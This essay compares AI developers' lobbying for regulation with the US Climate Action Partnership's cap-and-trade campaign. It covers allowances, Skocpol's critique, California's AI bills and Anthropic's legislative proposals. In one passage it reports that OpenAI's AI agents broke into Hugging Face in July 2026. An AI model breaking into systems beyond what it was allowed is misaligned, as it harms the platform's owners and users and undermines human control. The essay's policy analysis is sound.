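# Frontier AI developers' support for regulation compared with the US Climate Action Partnership

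## The US Climate Action Partnership and the terms of the comparison

The US Climate Action Partnership (USCAP) was a coalition of large companies and environmental groups that formed in 2007 to win a federal law capping greenhouse gas emissions. Several members refined oil or burned coal for electricity and would have had to pay for their emissions under such a law. In 2009 the House of Representatives passed a bill that drew on the coalition's proposals. The Senate never voted on a companion bill, and the campaign ended in 2010 without a law.

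Since 2023, several frontier developers, companies that train the most capable general AI models, have also called for regulation of their own industry. Some have done so alongside safety groups, non-profit organisations that campaign for rules against severe harm from AI. If these efforts resemble USCAP, the safety groups may be conceding a great deal to partners who will leave once negotiations go against them. Judging the resemblance requires knowing that USCAP's members bargained largely over the right to emit carbon dioxide and who would get it for free.

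### How cap and trade works

Under cap and trade, the government sets a legal limit on total emissions and divides it into permits, called allowances, that companies can buy and sell. In the US House and Senate bills of 2009, each allowance covered one ton of carbon dioxide or its equivalent, according to *Climate Change*, the Congressional Research Service's comparison of the two. A company must hand in an allowance for every ton it emits, and the government issues fewer allowances over time.

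Take two power companies, A and B, that each emit 100 tons a year, and a cap of 160 tons. Company A can cut up to 40 tons at $10 a ton. Every cut at company B costs $50 a ton. Suppose allowances trade at $30. A would rather cut a ton for $10 than use up a permit worth $30, and B would rather buy a permit for $30 than cut for $50, so A makes all 40 tons of cuts, at a cost of $400. That happens whoever owns the allowances at the start:

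| Who gets the 160 allowances | Total emissions | Company A | Company B | Government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government auctions them all | 160 tons | −$2,200 | −$3,000 | +$4,800 |
| 80 free to each company | 160 tons | +$200 | −$600 | $0 |
| All free to B | 160 tons | −$2,200 | +$1,800 | $0 |

Each row of dollar amounts adds up to a loss of $400, which is the cost of the emissions cuts, and everything else is a transfer. Giving allowances away leaves the cap unchanged but enriches some companies at the expense of others, or of the taxpayers who would have received the auction revenue.

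Economists call this the independence property, and it lets legislators hand out allowances to win over opponents without weakening the environmental result. Legal Planet's *To auction or not to auction* (2009) observed that promises of free allowances may persuade emitters to join, or at least to fight less hard. The economist Robert Stavins defended the House bill's free allowances on these grounds in Grist's *The wonderful politics of cap-and-trade*. Hahn and Stavins found support for the property in some cap-and-trade programmes but not in others. They wrote that it can fail because of market power, transaction costs, companies that do not minimise their costs, or allocations that depend on what a company does later. Such failures mostly make the cuts more expensive, since the number of allowances is still fixed.

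Offsets can do more damage. An offset is a credit for emissions cut somewhere outside the cap, which a company may use in place of an allowance. Suppose company B pays a landowner not to clear a forest and receives 20 offsets for the 20 tons of carbon dioxide that the clearing would have released. A and B may now emit 180 tons between them. The atmosphere is no worse off if the landowner was about to clear the forest, but if the forest was never in danger, the cap has in effect risen from 160 tons to 180. This was a real risk in 2009. The ThinkProgress climate blog post *NRDC and EDF endorse the weak, coal-friendly, rip-offset-heavy USCAP climate plan* cited a Stanford analysis that estimated that between one third and two thirds of the credits in the Kyoto Protocol's offset scheme were doubtful.

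So a concession to industry can be one of two quite different things. Free allowances cost somebody money, and weak offsets cost emission cuts.

### From the launch to the Blueprint

USCAP grew out of conversations that began in 2004 between the heads of General Electric, the World Resources Institute and the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF). The fullest history is *The Too Polite Revolution* (2013), for which the journalists Bartosiewicz and Miley interviewed more than seventy-five people from all sides of the campaign. The coalition launched on 22 January 2007 with four environmental groups and ten companies. The groups were EDF (then called Environmental Defense), the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), the Pew Center on Global Climate Change and the World Resources Institute. The launch statement, NRDC's *Major Businesses and Environmental Leaders Unite to Call for Swift Action*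 (2007), names four power companies (Duke Energy, PG&E, PNM Resources and FPL Group), four manufacturers (General Electric, DuPont, Caterpillar and the aluminium producer Alcoa), the oil company BP America and the bank Lehman Brothers.

ConocoPhillips joined that April, and Shell, Dow Chemical, Rio Tinto and the Nature Conservancy also became members. The coalition had 32 members by the end of 2008. It had 26 corporations and five environmental groups when it published its detailed plan two weeks later, according to PE Media Network's *US*. The drop of one is consistent with the exit of the National Wildlife Federation, which left just before publication because it wanted a stronger plan and thought it was too early to offer a compromise.

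From July 2006, staff from USCAP's member organisations met at a mediation firm's offices in Washington and discussed each point until everyone agreed. Michael Parr, a DuPont manager, recalled "literally thousands of hours in that room". The environmental groups wanted emissions in 2020 to be 25 to 40 percent below their 1990 level. The electric utilities wanted the largest share of free allowances, in proportion to their past emissions, and the oil refiners also wanted a sizable share.

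Throughout this period the coalition supported a cap in principle, meaning that it publicly called for regulation without naming a bill. Endorsement of a bill, meaning a company's public support for a named bill with a known text, was much harder to get. In 2007 Duke's chief executive praised a Senate bill with a "safety valve", a ceiling on the price of allowances, but the coalition's environmental members opposed it because they thought the ceiling undermined the cap. In 2008 a stricter bill from Senators Joseph Lieberman and John Warner got 48 votes in the Senate, 12 short of the 60 needed to end debate and force a vote. Bartosiewicz and Miley found that only six of USCAP's companies and three of its environmental groups supported that bill.

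The members finally agreed on a plan on 15 January 2009, five days before Barack Obama took office. USCAP's *A Blueprint for Legislative Action* (2009) set out emission targets, rules for offsets and principles for handing out allowances. The members could agree only on a range for the 2012 and 2020 targets, and a footnote left each of them free to lobby for its preferred figure within that range.

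The Blueprint explained that USCAP recommended generous limits on offsets to hold down the cost of meeting its stringent target. It asked Congress to allow 2 billion tons of offsets a year at first and to let a new Carbon Market Board raise the limit to 3 billion. It also proposed a reserve of further offsets that would be released if allowance prices rose too high. Similarly, USCAP's members accepted emission limits for new coal plants on condition that Congress paid companies in cash for capturing and burying carbon dioxide, at an estimated $90 a ton for the first projects.

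The limits on offsets may have been too generous. American emissions in 2005 were about 7.2 billion tons, so the 2020 target required a cut of 1.0 to 1.4 billion tons. ThinkProgress pointed out that the permitted offsets were larger than that entire cut. On paper, companies could have met the 2020 target while barely reducing their own emissions. USCAP answered that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) would certify only offsets that were additional, verifiable and permanent, but this safeguard depended on the quality of the certification, which was never tested. EDF's president, Fred Krupp, emphasized the limit on emissions, saying "the cap is the key" in EDF's *Breakthrough Climate Change Agreement Opens Door for Federal Action in 2009*.

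### The House bill and the end in the Senate

Representatives Henry Waxman and Edward Markey introduced the American Clean Energy and Security Act on 15 May 2009. They used the Blueprint as a foundation, according to Inside Climate News' *Oil Giants BP, ConocoPhillips Drop Out of US Climate Action Partnership* (2010). A comparison of the Blueprint with the economy-wide goals and allowance rules in the House bill, as the Congressional Research Service described them, bears this out:

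| | USCAP Blueprint, January 2009 | Waxman–Markey bill, June 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions in 2012, as a share of 2005 | 97–102% | 97% |
| Emissions in 2020 | 80–86% | 80% |
| Emissions in 2030 | 58% | 58% |
| Emissions in 2050 | 20% | 17% |
| Offsets a year | 2 billion tons at first, up to 3 billion | 2 billion tons |
| Allowances | "Significant portion" free at first, then phased out | About 16% auctioned in 2016, about 65% in 2030 |

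The free allowances are stronger evidence of USCAP's influence than the matching targets. NRDC's *Business and Environmental Leaders Release Landmark Blueprint for Climate Protection Legislation* shows that USCAP had chosen targets in line with Obama's own proposals. But Obama had campaigned on auctioning every allowance, and the House deal gave away 85 percent of them in the first year, according to Scientific American's *How Should the U.S. Apportion the Right to Pollute?*, so the bill was closer to USCAP's position than to his. USCAP was not the only party asking for free allowances. Representative Joe Barton, a Republican opponent, accused the Democrats of using them to buy votes in committee.

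The House passed the bill on 26 June 2009 by 219 votes to 212 (Congressional Research Service, *Greenhouse Gas Legislation*, 2009). LCV's *Climate Change and Clean Energy* noted that this was the first time either house of Congress had passed an economy-wide cap on greenhouse gases. According to ProPublica's *House Vote 477*, 211 Democrats and eight Republicans voted for the bill, and 44 Democrats voted against it.

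The coalition began to shrink on 16 February 2010, when BP, ConocoPhillips and Caterpillar let their memberships lapse. The two oil companies complained that the bills in Congress had departed from the Blueprint on transport fuels and put too much of the cost on their sector. Their complaint had some merit, since supporters of coal had won several concessions while Congress was writing the legislation. ConocoPhillips (2010) said in the same announcement that it still had "a strong commitment to a federal legislative solution". It had gone back from supporting a written plan to supporting legislation in principle. Shell stayed, and USCAP said that three new companies had joined over the previous year.

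On 22 July 2010, Senate Democratic leader Harry Reid told reporters that Democrats did not have the votes for a bill capping emissions (PolitiFact, *Cap and trade will have to wait, say Senate leaders*, 2010). He said that no Republican would back a comprehensive energy bill (WBUR, 2010). Explanations for the defeat differ. The best known is in *Naming the Problem* (2013), where the political scientist Theda Skocpol blamed a strategy of insider bargaining that had no broad movement behind it.

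### Frontier developers and the laws in dispute

The American frontier developers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The safety groups include Encode and the Future of Life Institute. The two sides have argued over several kinds of law that are easy to confuse. Under licensing, a developer needs government permission before it trains or releases a model. Under a blocking power, a developer needs no permission, but an authority can legally stop the release or use of a model it judges too dangerous. A transparency law requires developers to publish their safety plans and report incidents, without giving the government power to approve or veto models. The public and the courts can hold developers to what they have published. Some bills also require an independent evaluator, an outside body that tests the models or audits the developer's safety practices.

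The laws that states have passed are at the lighter end of this range. OpenAI publicly advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules up to June 2026 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. California's SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, signed in September and December 2025 respectively, are transparency laws with no shutdown requirement. Illinois lawmakers went further in SB 315 and made independent evaluation compulsory. At the federal level, the White House considered a compulsory review of the most capable models in the spring of 2026 but settled on a voluntary one in June. That same month, the government used export controls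 to bar people who are not US citizens from two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. Officials can therefore restrict a model in some circumstances, but export controls were designed for other purposes and are narrower than a general power to block models.

The question of whether the states or the federal government should make the rules underlies these disputes. Federal law can preempt, or override, state law. It can replace everything the states have done, or it can set a floor, a minimum standard that states may exceed. In 2025 Congress debated and dropped a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national framework that would preempt state laws it considers cumbersome. USCAP's companies wanted something similar for carbon. ConocoPhillips's chief executive told investors in 2007 that the company did not want 50 states with 50 programmes.

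### Four questions for both cases

We can compare the two cases without assuming the answer by asking why the companies joined, what they obtained, whether anything bound them to stay, and what votes or laws they delivered.

USCAP's companies had mixed reasons for joining. Most expected a climate law soon and wanted to help write it, partly to prevent regulation by the EPA. "You're either at the table or on the menu," DuPont's Parr told Bartosiewicz and Miley. Some also stood to profit. General Electric was the country's largest maker of wind turbines, and DuPont made fourteen of the products that went into each one. But Duke Energy was building two coal plants when it joined. These motives matter because some last longer than others. A company that fears a worse law has less reason to bargain once the fear passes, whereas a company that sells wind turbines still wants a price on carbon.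 So it helps to know what an AI developer expected to happen if it stayed out.

Measuring what the companies obtained takes more care, and the worked example shows one way to do it. A concession may shift costs from one company to another, as free allowances do, or loosen the emissions limit itself, as weak offsets do. AI bills contain no allowances, so the concessions are in their provisions: which developers a bill covers, whether an outsider checks their work, whether anyone can stop a release, and whether the states lose their own powers. Exempting small developers changes who bears the burden, while removing the power to block a release changes how much protection the public gets. If enough concessions benefit the companies and harm the public, the result is regulatory capture, in which regulation serves the industry it regulates.

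Very little kept USCAP's members from leaving. The coalition asked for the personal involvement of chief executives and an annual fee of up to $100,000, a small sum for an oil company. *Oil majors go solo with emissions campaign* quotes a statement in which USCAP described itself as an organisation "whose membership changes periodically". Members also did not have to give up their other lobbying. BP, ConocoPhillips and Shell all belonged to the American Petroleum Institute while it was organising rallies against cap and trade, as Inside Climate News reported. A company could therefore fund lobbying both for and against cap and trade. An AI developer's public endorsements can be checked in a similar way, by comparing them with the positions of the trade associations and political committees it funds.

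USCAP's only legislative success was a narrow win in the House. If the eight Republicans who voted for the bill had opposed it, it would have failed by 211 to 220, so winning over even a few members mattered. The roll call doesn't show whether USCAP's companies won them over. Several states have already passed AI laws, so supporters of AI developers can point to more legislative successes than USCAP could. But a developer that endorses a bill when it is already likely to pass contributes much less than one whose support changes votes, so the timing of each endorsement matters as much as the endorsement itself.

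## The case that bargaining with AI developers would repeat the climate coalition's failure

USCAP's environmental members expected their corporate partners to help bring in Republican votes, but those votes never came in the Senate. Skocpol centres her explanation of the defeat on that expectation, arguing that the groups treated an agreement with companies as a substitute for organised public support. AI safety groups that negotiate with developers could make the same mistake.

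### Skocpol's argument

Her account begins in 1986, when EDF's Fred Krupp called on environmentalists to work with business and use markets, and to rely less on lawsuits and regulation. Four years later Congress adopted a trading system for the power-plant emissions that cause acid rain, with support from EDF, an electricity executive and a Republican president. The system cut emissions more than expected and cost less than expected. The climate campaigners of the 2000s hoped to repeat that success on a much larger scale.

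The campaigners needed Republican votes because Democrats from coal and oil states were likely to vote no. Skocpol thinks they simply assumed that business had great influence over Republicans and that a few willing chief executives might therefore win some of them over, although the environmental movement's own figures were evidence against this. The League of Conservation Voters scores every member of Congress from 0 to 100 on environmental votes. Skocpol averaged the scores by party and found that the gap between the parties grew from 29 points in 1990 to 63.5 in 2000 and 73.5 in 2010. Campaigners had particular hopes for John McCain, the Republican senator who had co-sponsored cap-and-trade bills in 2003 and 2005, but from 2007 to 2009 his scores were lower than those of his party's leaders in Congress.

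The Tea Party, a conservative protest movement, emerged within weeks of Obama's inauguration. Its supporters went to town-hall meetings in August 2009 to berate Democrats who had voted for the House bill. In the 2010 primaries, they helped defeat several Republicans they considered too moderate, including Representative Mike Castle, who had supported cap and trade. Endorsements from chief executives did little to reassure Republican senators who feared losing a primary.

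Skocpol also argued that negotiating weakened the environmental groups. Unlike USCAP's companies, EDF and NRDC could not lobby on both sides. They could hardly campaign for a tougher bill while defending the compromises they had just made, and they needed a law more than their partners did. She concluded that this was why they kept making concessions on free allowances and offsets.

The climate campaign spent heavily on reaching the public. Al Gore's Alliance for Climate Protection had $80 million to $100 million a year. Another campaign, Clean Energy Works, spent about $50 million on advertising and reportedly sent some 200 organisers to 28 states, but it started only after the House had voted. Most advertisements promised jobs and energy independence in general terms. In a May 2009 Rasmussen poll, only 24 percent of respondents said they understood what "cap and trade" meant. Opponents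 had a simpler message, that the bill would cost each family up to $3,100 a year.

Skocpol contrasted this with the campaign for health reform, which succeeded in the same Congress. Health Care for America Now (HCAN), a coalition of unions, consumer groups and community groups, had $47 million for two years, less than Gore's organisation had for one. It began organising across dozens of states in 2008, well before there was a bill. Its members agreed on detailed demands, including a "public option", a government insurance plan that people could choose instead of a private one. They also named the insurance companies as their opponents.

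In January 2010, Republican Scott Brown won a Massachusetts Senate seat, giving his party enough votes to block the health bill under the usual rules. HCAN gave up the public option, and its local groups kept pressing House Democrats to pass what remained. The law passed in March. When the climate bill stalled that spring, it had no comparable network behind it.

Skocpol expected that reformers would still need to compromise with business, but she wanted a movement that could put pressure on politicians from outside and a policy that voters could understand. Her example of such a policy was a 2009 bill from Senators Maria Cantwell and Susan Collins to sell all the permits and return most of the money to the public, at about $1,100 a year for a family of four. Mike Tidwell, who had tried out the idea as a grassroots organiser in the Chesapeake region, supported her in Grist's *Harvard professor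 has it right*.

### What her critics said

Eric Pooley, a vice-president of EDF who had written a book about the campaign, replied in Grist that USCAP was only one part of the strategy. He credited the coalition with ending big business's effective veto over climate legislation and called it the main reason the House bill passed. The campaigners had also sought allies among unions, veterans and faith groups, but those alliances were weaker. The 2008 election had given them a brief opportunity, with no time to build a grassroots movement first. Pooley thought the plan was sound and the execution had failed.

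However, Pooley also recalled that many environmental groups with strong local networks stayed on the sidelines because the bill's contents did not excite them, which supports Skocpol's argument. Those contents were partly concessions to keep companies on board, so the inside strategy may have lost the campaign some outside support.

David Roberts, who covered the fight for Grist, accepted most of Skocpol's diagnosis but warned against judging the strategy in hindsight. He thought the bill would have passed if opponents had been unable to filibuster it or the recession had come at another time, and that everyone would have praised USCAP's strategy. The blogger Joe Romm went further and insisted that the bill had 51 votes in the Senate, enough to pass it under special budget rules.

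Skocpol answered in Grist that there was no evidence for Romm's claim. In April 2009 more than two dozen Democrats had joined Republicans in voting to rule out the 51-vote route for climate legislation. Many Democrats from the Midwest and elsewhere did not want a majority vote to put them on the spot, and she thought only pressure from their own constituents would change that. This makes one of Roberts's alternative histories harder to believe, because many Democrats wanted to keep the filibuster, and removing it would have taken some of the political pressure the climate campaign lacked.

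Her answer on the recession is weaker. She pointed out that health reform passed during the same recession. But a recession makes people worry about losing their health insurance, which helps health reform, and about their energy costs, which hurts climate legislation.

A larger problem with the health comparison is that Democrats had wanted health reform for decades and could pass it without Republican votes, so HCAN was mostly pressing legislators who already tended to support reform. Cap and trade, however, split the Democrats by region. A network like HCAN's might have moved some of those who voted against it in the House, but the two campaigns differed in too many ways for one success and one failure to settle the matter. Roberts also questioned the comparison in a second Grist post. According to the *Columbia Journalism Review*, he thought a carbon price would require both a broader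 coalition and changes to American politics, such as ending the power of the filibuster. Legal Planet's *The Death of Climate Legislation Revisited* argued that the American system has so many obstacles that most legislation fails, so a failure needs no special explanation.

Narassimhan, Koester and Gallagher (2022) found in *Carbon Pricing in the US* that many advocacy groups had supported carbon-pricing proposals in Congress since 2009, but that the supporters kept changing and no proposal became law. Advocacy alone was not enough. This is only a partial test of Skocpol's argument, however, because she had called for a lasting alliance.

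The states did better, partly by bargaining with companies. When north-eastern states designed an emissions cap for power plants, electricity generators wanted free allowances, but other utilities, such as National Grid, accepted auctions if the proceeds went to consumers. State officials used this split to push for auctions, and between 2008 and 2019 the states sold about 80 percent of their allowances. A deal with business can therefore include far fewer giveaways than the House bill did. It probably helped that public officials ran the negotiations and could use the companies' disagreements.

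### Applying the argument to AI

Nobody appears to have compared AI developers' lobbying with USCAP in print, though writers have drawn other lessons from climate policy. The World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) treats tradable permits as a possible model for AI rules. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt development of the most advanced AI, told Transformer in *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* (2025) that climate campaigning had taught him not to trust industry, citing Exxon's dishonesty about fossil fuels. Several critics of the developers have made parts of the argument that results from extending Skocpol's reasoning to AI, but none appears to have made the whole argument.

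Suppose a safety group is promoting a bill that requires independent evaluation of powerful models, and a developer offers to endorse the bill if the group drops that requirement. If the group refuses, there may be no law and the developer can carry on as before, so the developer loses much less from a failed negotiation than the group does. If the group accepts, it has to defend the weaker bill to its supporters. It also becomes reluctant to tell the public that the developer is reckless, because the developer's goodwill is its main asset in the legislature. If the developer later decides that even the weaker bill is too burdensome, the group has lost its partner and has no organised public to turn to.

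It is easy to believe that AI developers would act as the coalition's oil companies did. Transformer reported that Leading the Future, a network of political fundraising committees, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour the AI industry and oppose those who do not. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. This resembles the oil companies' membership of a trade association that fought cap and trade, although one executive's money is weaker evidence about a company than membership fees the company itself pays.

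There is less evidence that safety groups accept weak bills. In 2026 Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte presented a draft of the Great American AI Act, which the policy writer Anton Leicht described in *The Flood* as a trade. The draft would have turned the most ambitious state rules on frontier AI into federal law, made them easier to enforce and strengthened the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In exchange, it would have preempted many state laws on AI development. Leicht thought the safety gains were real, but prominent safety groups forcefully rejected the draft, whereas EDF and NRDC never walked away from a deal.

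Refusing to bargain has its own risks. Skocpol also criticised the environmental groups to USCAP's left for never asking whether they could have helped get basic controls through the Senate and strengthened them later. But the climate activist Bill McKibben argued in Grist's *Beyond baby steps* that, although partial reform had helped in health care, a small price on carbon would no longer achieve much after so much delay. People who expect dangerous AI within a few years can make the same argument against a transparency law that Congress might strengthen a decade later.

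Safety groups also have allies other than the developers. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* credited a broad coalition with twice stopping Congress from overriding state AI laws without setting a meaningful federal standard. The coalition included child-safety groups, traditional AI safety advocates, the right-wing commentator Steve Bannon and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders. USCAP's environmental members had no comparable coalition in 2010. But blocking a bill in Congress is much easier than passing one. Bannon and Sanders could oppose preemption together without agreeing on what a federal AI law should contain, but a group that wants new safety rules eventually needs allies who agree on what those rules should be.

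### Public advocacy as the alternative

Some advocates want the AI safety movement to put far more effort into winning public support. A 2025 report by the research group Social Change Lab, quoted in Transformer, found that most AI safety advocacy had been expert-driven and aimed at insiders. This approach produced results, including President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and parts of the European Union's AI Act. President Trump has since revoked the order, and by late 2025 the EU was preparing to weaken and delay its law. An organised public might have defended the European law better, but it is less clear that it could have saved the order, since a new president can revoke such orders at will.

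PauseAI argued in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* (2026) that politicians hear convincing warnings about AI but face no voters who will reward them for acting. A member of the European Parliament had told the group that she agreed with it but could do nothing without public support. PauseAI had raised only about $600,000 since 2023, so nobody has yet tried to build such a movement with anything like HCAN's resources.

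*Shift Resources to Advocacy Now* (2025) estimated that American AI governance had three researchers for every advocate, and called this ratio backwards. Its author was an advocate from the Center for AI Policy, a group that drafted AI legislation. Developers have an incentive to release models too early, and people understand that incentive fairly well, but changing it takes political effort. The essay argues for moving money from research to advocacy, including ordinary meetings with congressional staff, but it gives little reason to avoid bargaining with companies. The author also wanted every bill to have sponsors from both parties, whereas Skocpol had given up on Republicans and told climate campaigners to build a movement on the centre-left.

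Public concern about AI is widespread but poorly organised. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* cites polls from 2023 and 2024 in which 77 percent of Americans had little or no trust in businesses and government to use AI responsibly. Yet only a little over 1,000 people had committed to join a march on Washington named after the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Climate campaigners had the same trouble in 2009. As Roberts pointed out, they had plenty of favourable polls, but people who answer polls do not necessarily go to town-hall meetings or write to Congress.

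A crisis may not change this. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and many people took it as a warning. In *Notes from the other existential risk* (2026), a climate campaigner compared the aftermath with the response to hurricanes and floods, and expected attention to fade unless a movement kept up the pressure. A BP oil rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010, during the climate campaign, and some environmentalists thought they could have used the disaster to build mass support. Skocpol found this implausible because nobody had spent the preceding months organising for it.

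A movement would also need demands that ordinary people care about. *Notes from the other existential risk* reports an Anthropic survey in which 64 percent of respondents were worried about job losses and 27 percent about AI escaping human control, the lowest figure for any concern. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) suggests that concern about jobs, cyberattacks and surveillance could lead people to worry about the more extreme risks. Skocpol wanted to send families a cheque for a similar reason, to give people who did not think of themselves as environmentalists something of their own to defend. But a campaign built on jobs might win laws about jobs but none on catastrophic risk.

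Leicht, in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025), doubted that such a movement could work at all. He argued that supporters commit to specific demands and can see any change as a betrayal. HCAN is a counterexample, since it dropped its best-known demand in the final weeks and still kept its members working for the bill. But those members were established unions and consumer groups that had agreed on common principles in advance. Volunteers who joined a new movement to stop superintelligence might be less willing to settle for an audit requirement. Building a coalition as disciplined as HCAN would also take time, which is a problem for anyone who rejects gradual legislation because they think AI is moving too fast.

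The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is a demand made outside any bargain with the developers. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September 2026, and it has not become law. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. The magazine thought the ban would cover systems that already exist, as its headline shows.

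In the health debate, HCAN stood between the Washington negotiators and activists who wanted the government to insure everyone. The ban is closer to the activists' position. Its sponsors have not had to weaken it to keep a developer's support, but they cannot count on a developer to bring them votes. In November Casar named a narrower ban, covering only recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI), as a priority for the next Congress. That ban is more like the public option, a demand that industry would probably resist but that legislators could add to a bill they were already negotiating.

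## The case for bargaining with developers over laws that can pass

Some advocates of strict AI rules think safety groups have to bargain with developers, because a bill that every large company opposes is unlikely to become law. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made this case in a post on X in early December 2026, replying to a safety advocate who doubted that Anthropic would support strong legislation. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 included a translation of the whole post in *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026).

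### Amodei's account of two California bills

Amodei starts with SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. He remembers safety advocates being so enthusiastic that anyone following the debate on social media would have thought the bill very likely to pass. But Anthropic judged that the large AI companies all hated this bill far more than they hated legislation in general, and that it would almost certainly fail unless at least one of them was willing to stay neutral. He did not count Anthropic, which then had about 500 employees, as a large company.

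Anthropic therefore looked for a compromise. For several weeks Amodei spent hours a day rereading the bill, asking other companies about their objections and studying how laws had worked in other industries. He sketched several alternative designs, discussed them with the bill's sponsor and wrote most of the letter in which Anthropic proposed amendments. The company then tried to persuade the rest of the industry to soften its opposition. Amodei thinks this nearly worked, but the others still found the amended bill too strict. Anthropic believed any further concessions would make the bill not worth supporting.

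Even Anthropic's support was hesitant. Amodei told Newsom in a letter of 21 August 2024 that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but added that "we are not certain of this", according to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024). He says he also phoned the governor to repeat the message. He recalls that an investor threatened the company to make it oppose the bill outright, while safety advocates criticised it for asking for changes.

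Some of those advocates also regard SB 53, the transparency law that California passed a year later, as a watered-down version of what they wanted. Amodei gives a different explanation in his post. He writes that Anthropic had prepared a stronger draft, which the bill's author used as one of several sources, but that the author had to compromise so that at least one other large company, which Amodei does not name, could remain neutral. Anthropic publicly endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, the same month it became law, and was the first major AI company to do so, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic endorses California’s AI safety bill, SB 53*. The endorsement came too late to reveal much about Anthropic's influence. Most of the bargaining was private, so the account of who conceded what rests largely on Amodei's word.

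In both episodes, the neutrality that mattered came from a company other than Anthropic. A plausible reason is that legislators expect Anthropic to favour safety rules, so they learn more when a company that normally resists such rules drops its objections. But this lets the reluctant company limit how strict the bill will be without ever endorsing it.

### What developers can contribute

Amodei thinks developers also have knowledge that the people drafting laws lack. He argues that practical experience training and releasing models helps a company foresee how a rule would work and what bad incentives it might create. He concedes that Anthropic has biases, but asks safety advocates not to assume that every disagreement comes from commercial interest.

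Such experience might help with drafting problems like the one in SB 1047. The bill would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million to train. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported critics' worry that a fixed threshold would go out of date, covering routine models while missing smaller ones that became dangerous through more efficient training. Anthropic has not solved this problem, however, as its own 2026 proposal also uses a computing threshold to decide which models need testing.

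Amodei's own example is the power to block releases. A law could let an agency stop any release at its discretion, or it could make the agency justify each decision, perhaps in court. Amodei thinks the second option may be stricter in practice, because agencies with that much discretion often avoid developing a rigorous process and become lenient, whereas agencies that must explain themselves tend to be more careful. He may be right, but this is a claim about how government agencies behave, and training AI models gives a company no special insight into that.

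The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, argued that some AI harms would be irreversible, so the government should take a dangerous model down first and argue about it afterwards. He was answering Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, who wanted the Commerce Department to ask a federal court to block a model, and courts to act quickly in an emergency. Under Cimino's approach the model stays in use while the court decides, whereas under Mowshowitz's it is offline.

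A cooperative developer can also split the industry. Legislators can't easily check whether a rule is unworkable when every company insists it is, but if one company says it can comply, the others have to explain why they can't. Officials in the north-eastern states used a similar split among power companies to auction most of their carbon allowances.

Anthropic tries to create such splits by adopting a practice before any law requires it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei committed the company to hosting independent evaluators with access like that of employees, and called on governments to require the same of its competitors. Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* noted that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies, had recommended similar steps for the whole industry. Amodei calls this approach a "race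 to the top", and says other companies become much more interested in a safety practice once job candidates start turning them down over it.

But Anthropic is also competing to build more capable models. Amodei acknowledges that a company at the front of the field has more influence over the others but also speeds the field up. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz judged that the influence isn't worth the acceleration, because he considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate. The embedded evaluators could also be valuable because they would let outsiders see how a developer works, so legislators would depend less on developers' own claims about what is feasible.

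The remaining argument is for passing transparency laws before more detailed ones. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Amodei recalled that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly how the dangers would appear or how best to test for them. A detailed law written then might have produced pointless paperwork and missed the most important risks. He thought transparency laws would give legislators evidence they could later use to write more precise rules.

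### What Anthropic says it will support

By June 2026 Amodei believed the evidence had arrived. Anthropic released its Advanced AI Framework, a legislative proposal, alongside that essay. Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft, which must pass technical tests before they carry passengers, and wanted the government to be able to block models that failed. The November essay went further:

| | June 2026, in Amodei's summary | November 2026 |
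|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Prompt reports of safety incidents | Company assessments at the start of training or internal use, and public disclosure of serious incidents |
| Outside testing | Compulsory tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research | Compulsory tests by government agencies or organisations they license |
| Blocking power | Over release | Over release, internal use and training |
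| Embedded evaluators | Not mentioned | Compulsory at every frontier developer |
| Waiting period | Not mentioned | 60 to 90 days at first |

The waiting period is meant to slow recursive self-improvement. A developer that finished a model significantly more capable than its predecessors would have to wait before using it to help build the next one. A government agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version, and Amodei said the wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

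These delays would probably postpone automation only briefly. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) used a forecasting model from his group, the AI Futures Project, to estimate their effect. A wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would postpone them by about two and four weeks, respectively. Lifland stressed that these figures were very uncertain. He supports the idea but wants a longer wait.

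Amodei's last principle, which he calls pacing the frontier, would let an agency block models that pass certain capability thresholds unless their safety and security have improved to match. Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI*, pointed out that this comes close to a licence to train, because the agency could stop a training run even without an imminent danger. Lifland would rather limit the computing power that companies use for AI research, partly because it is hard to judge whether a model is safe enough.

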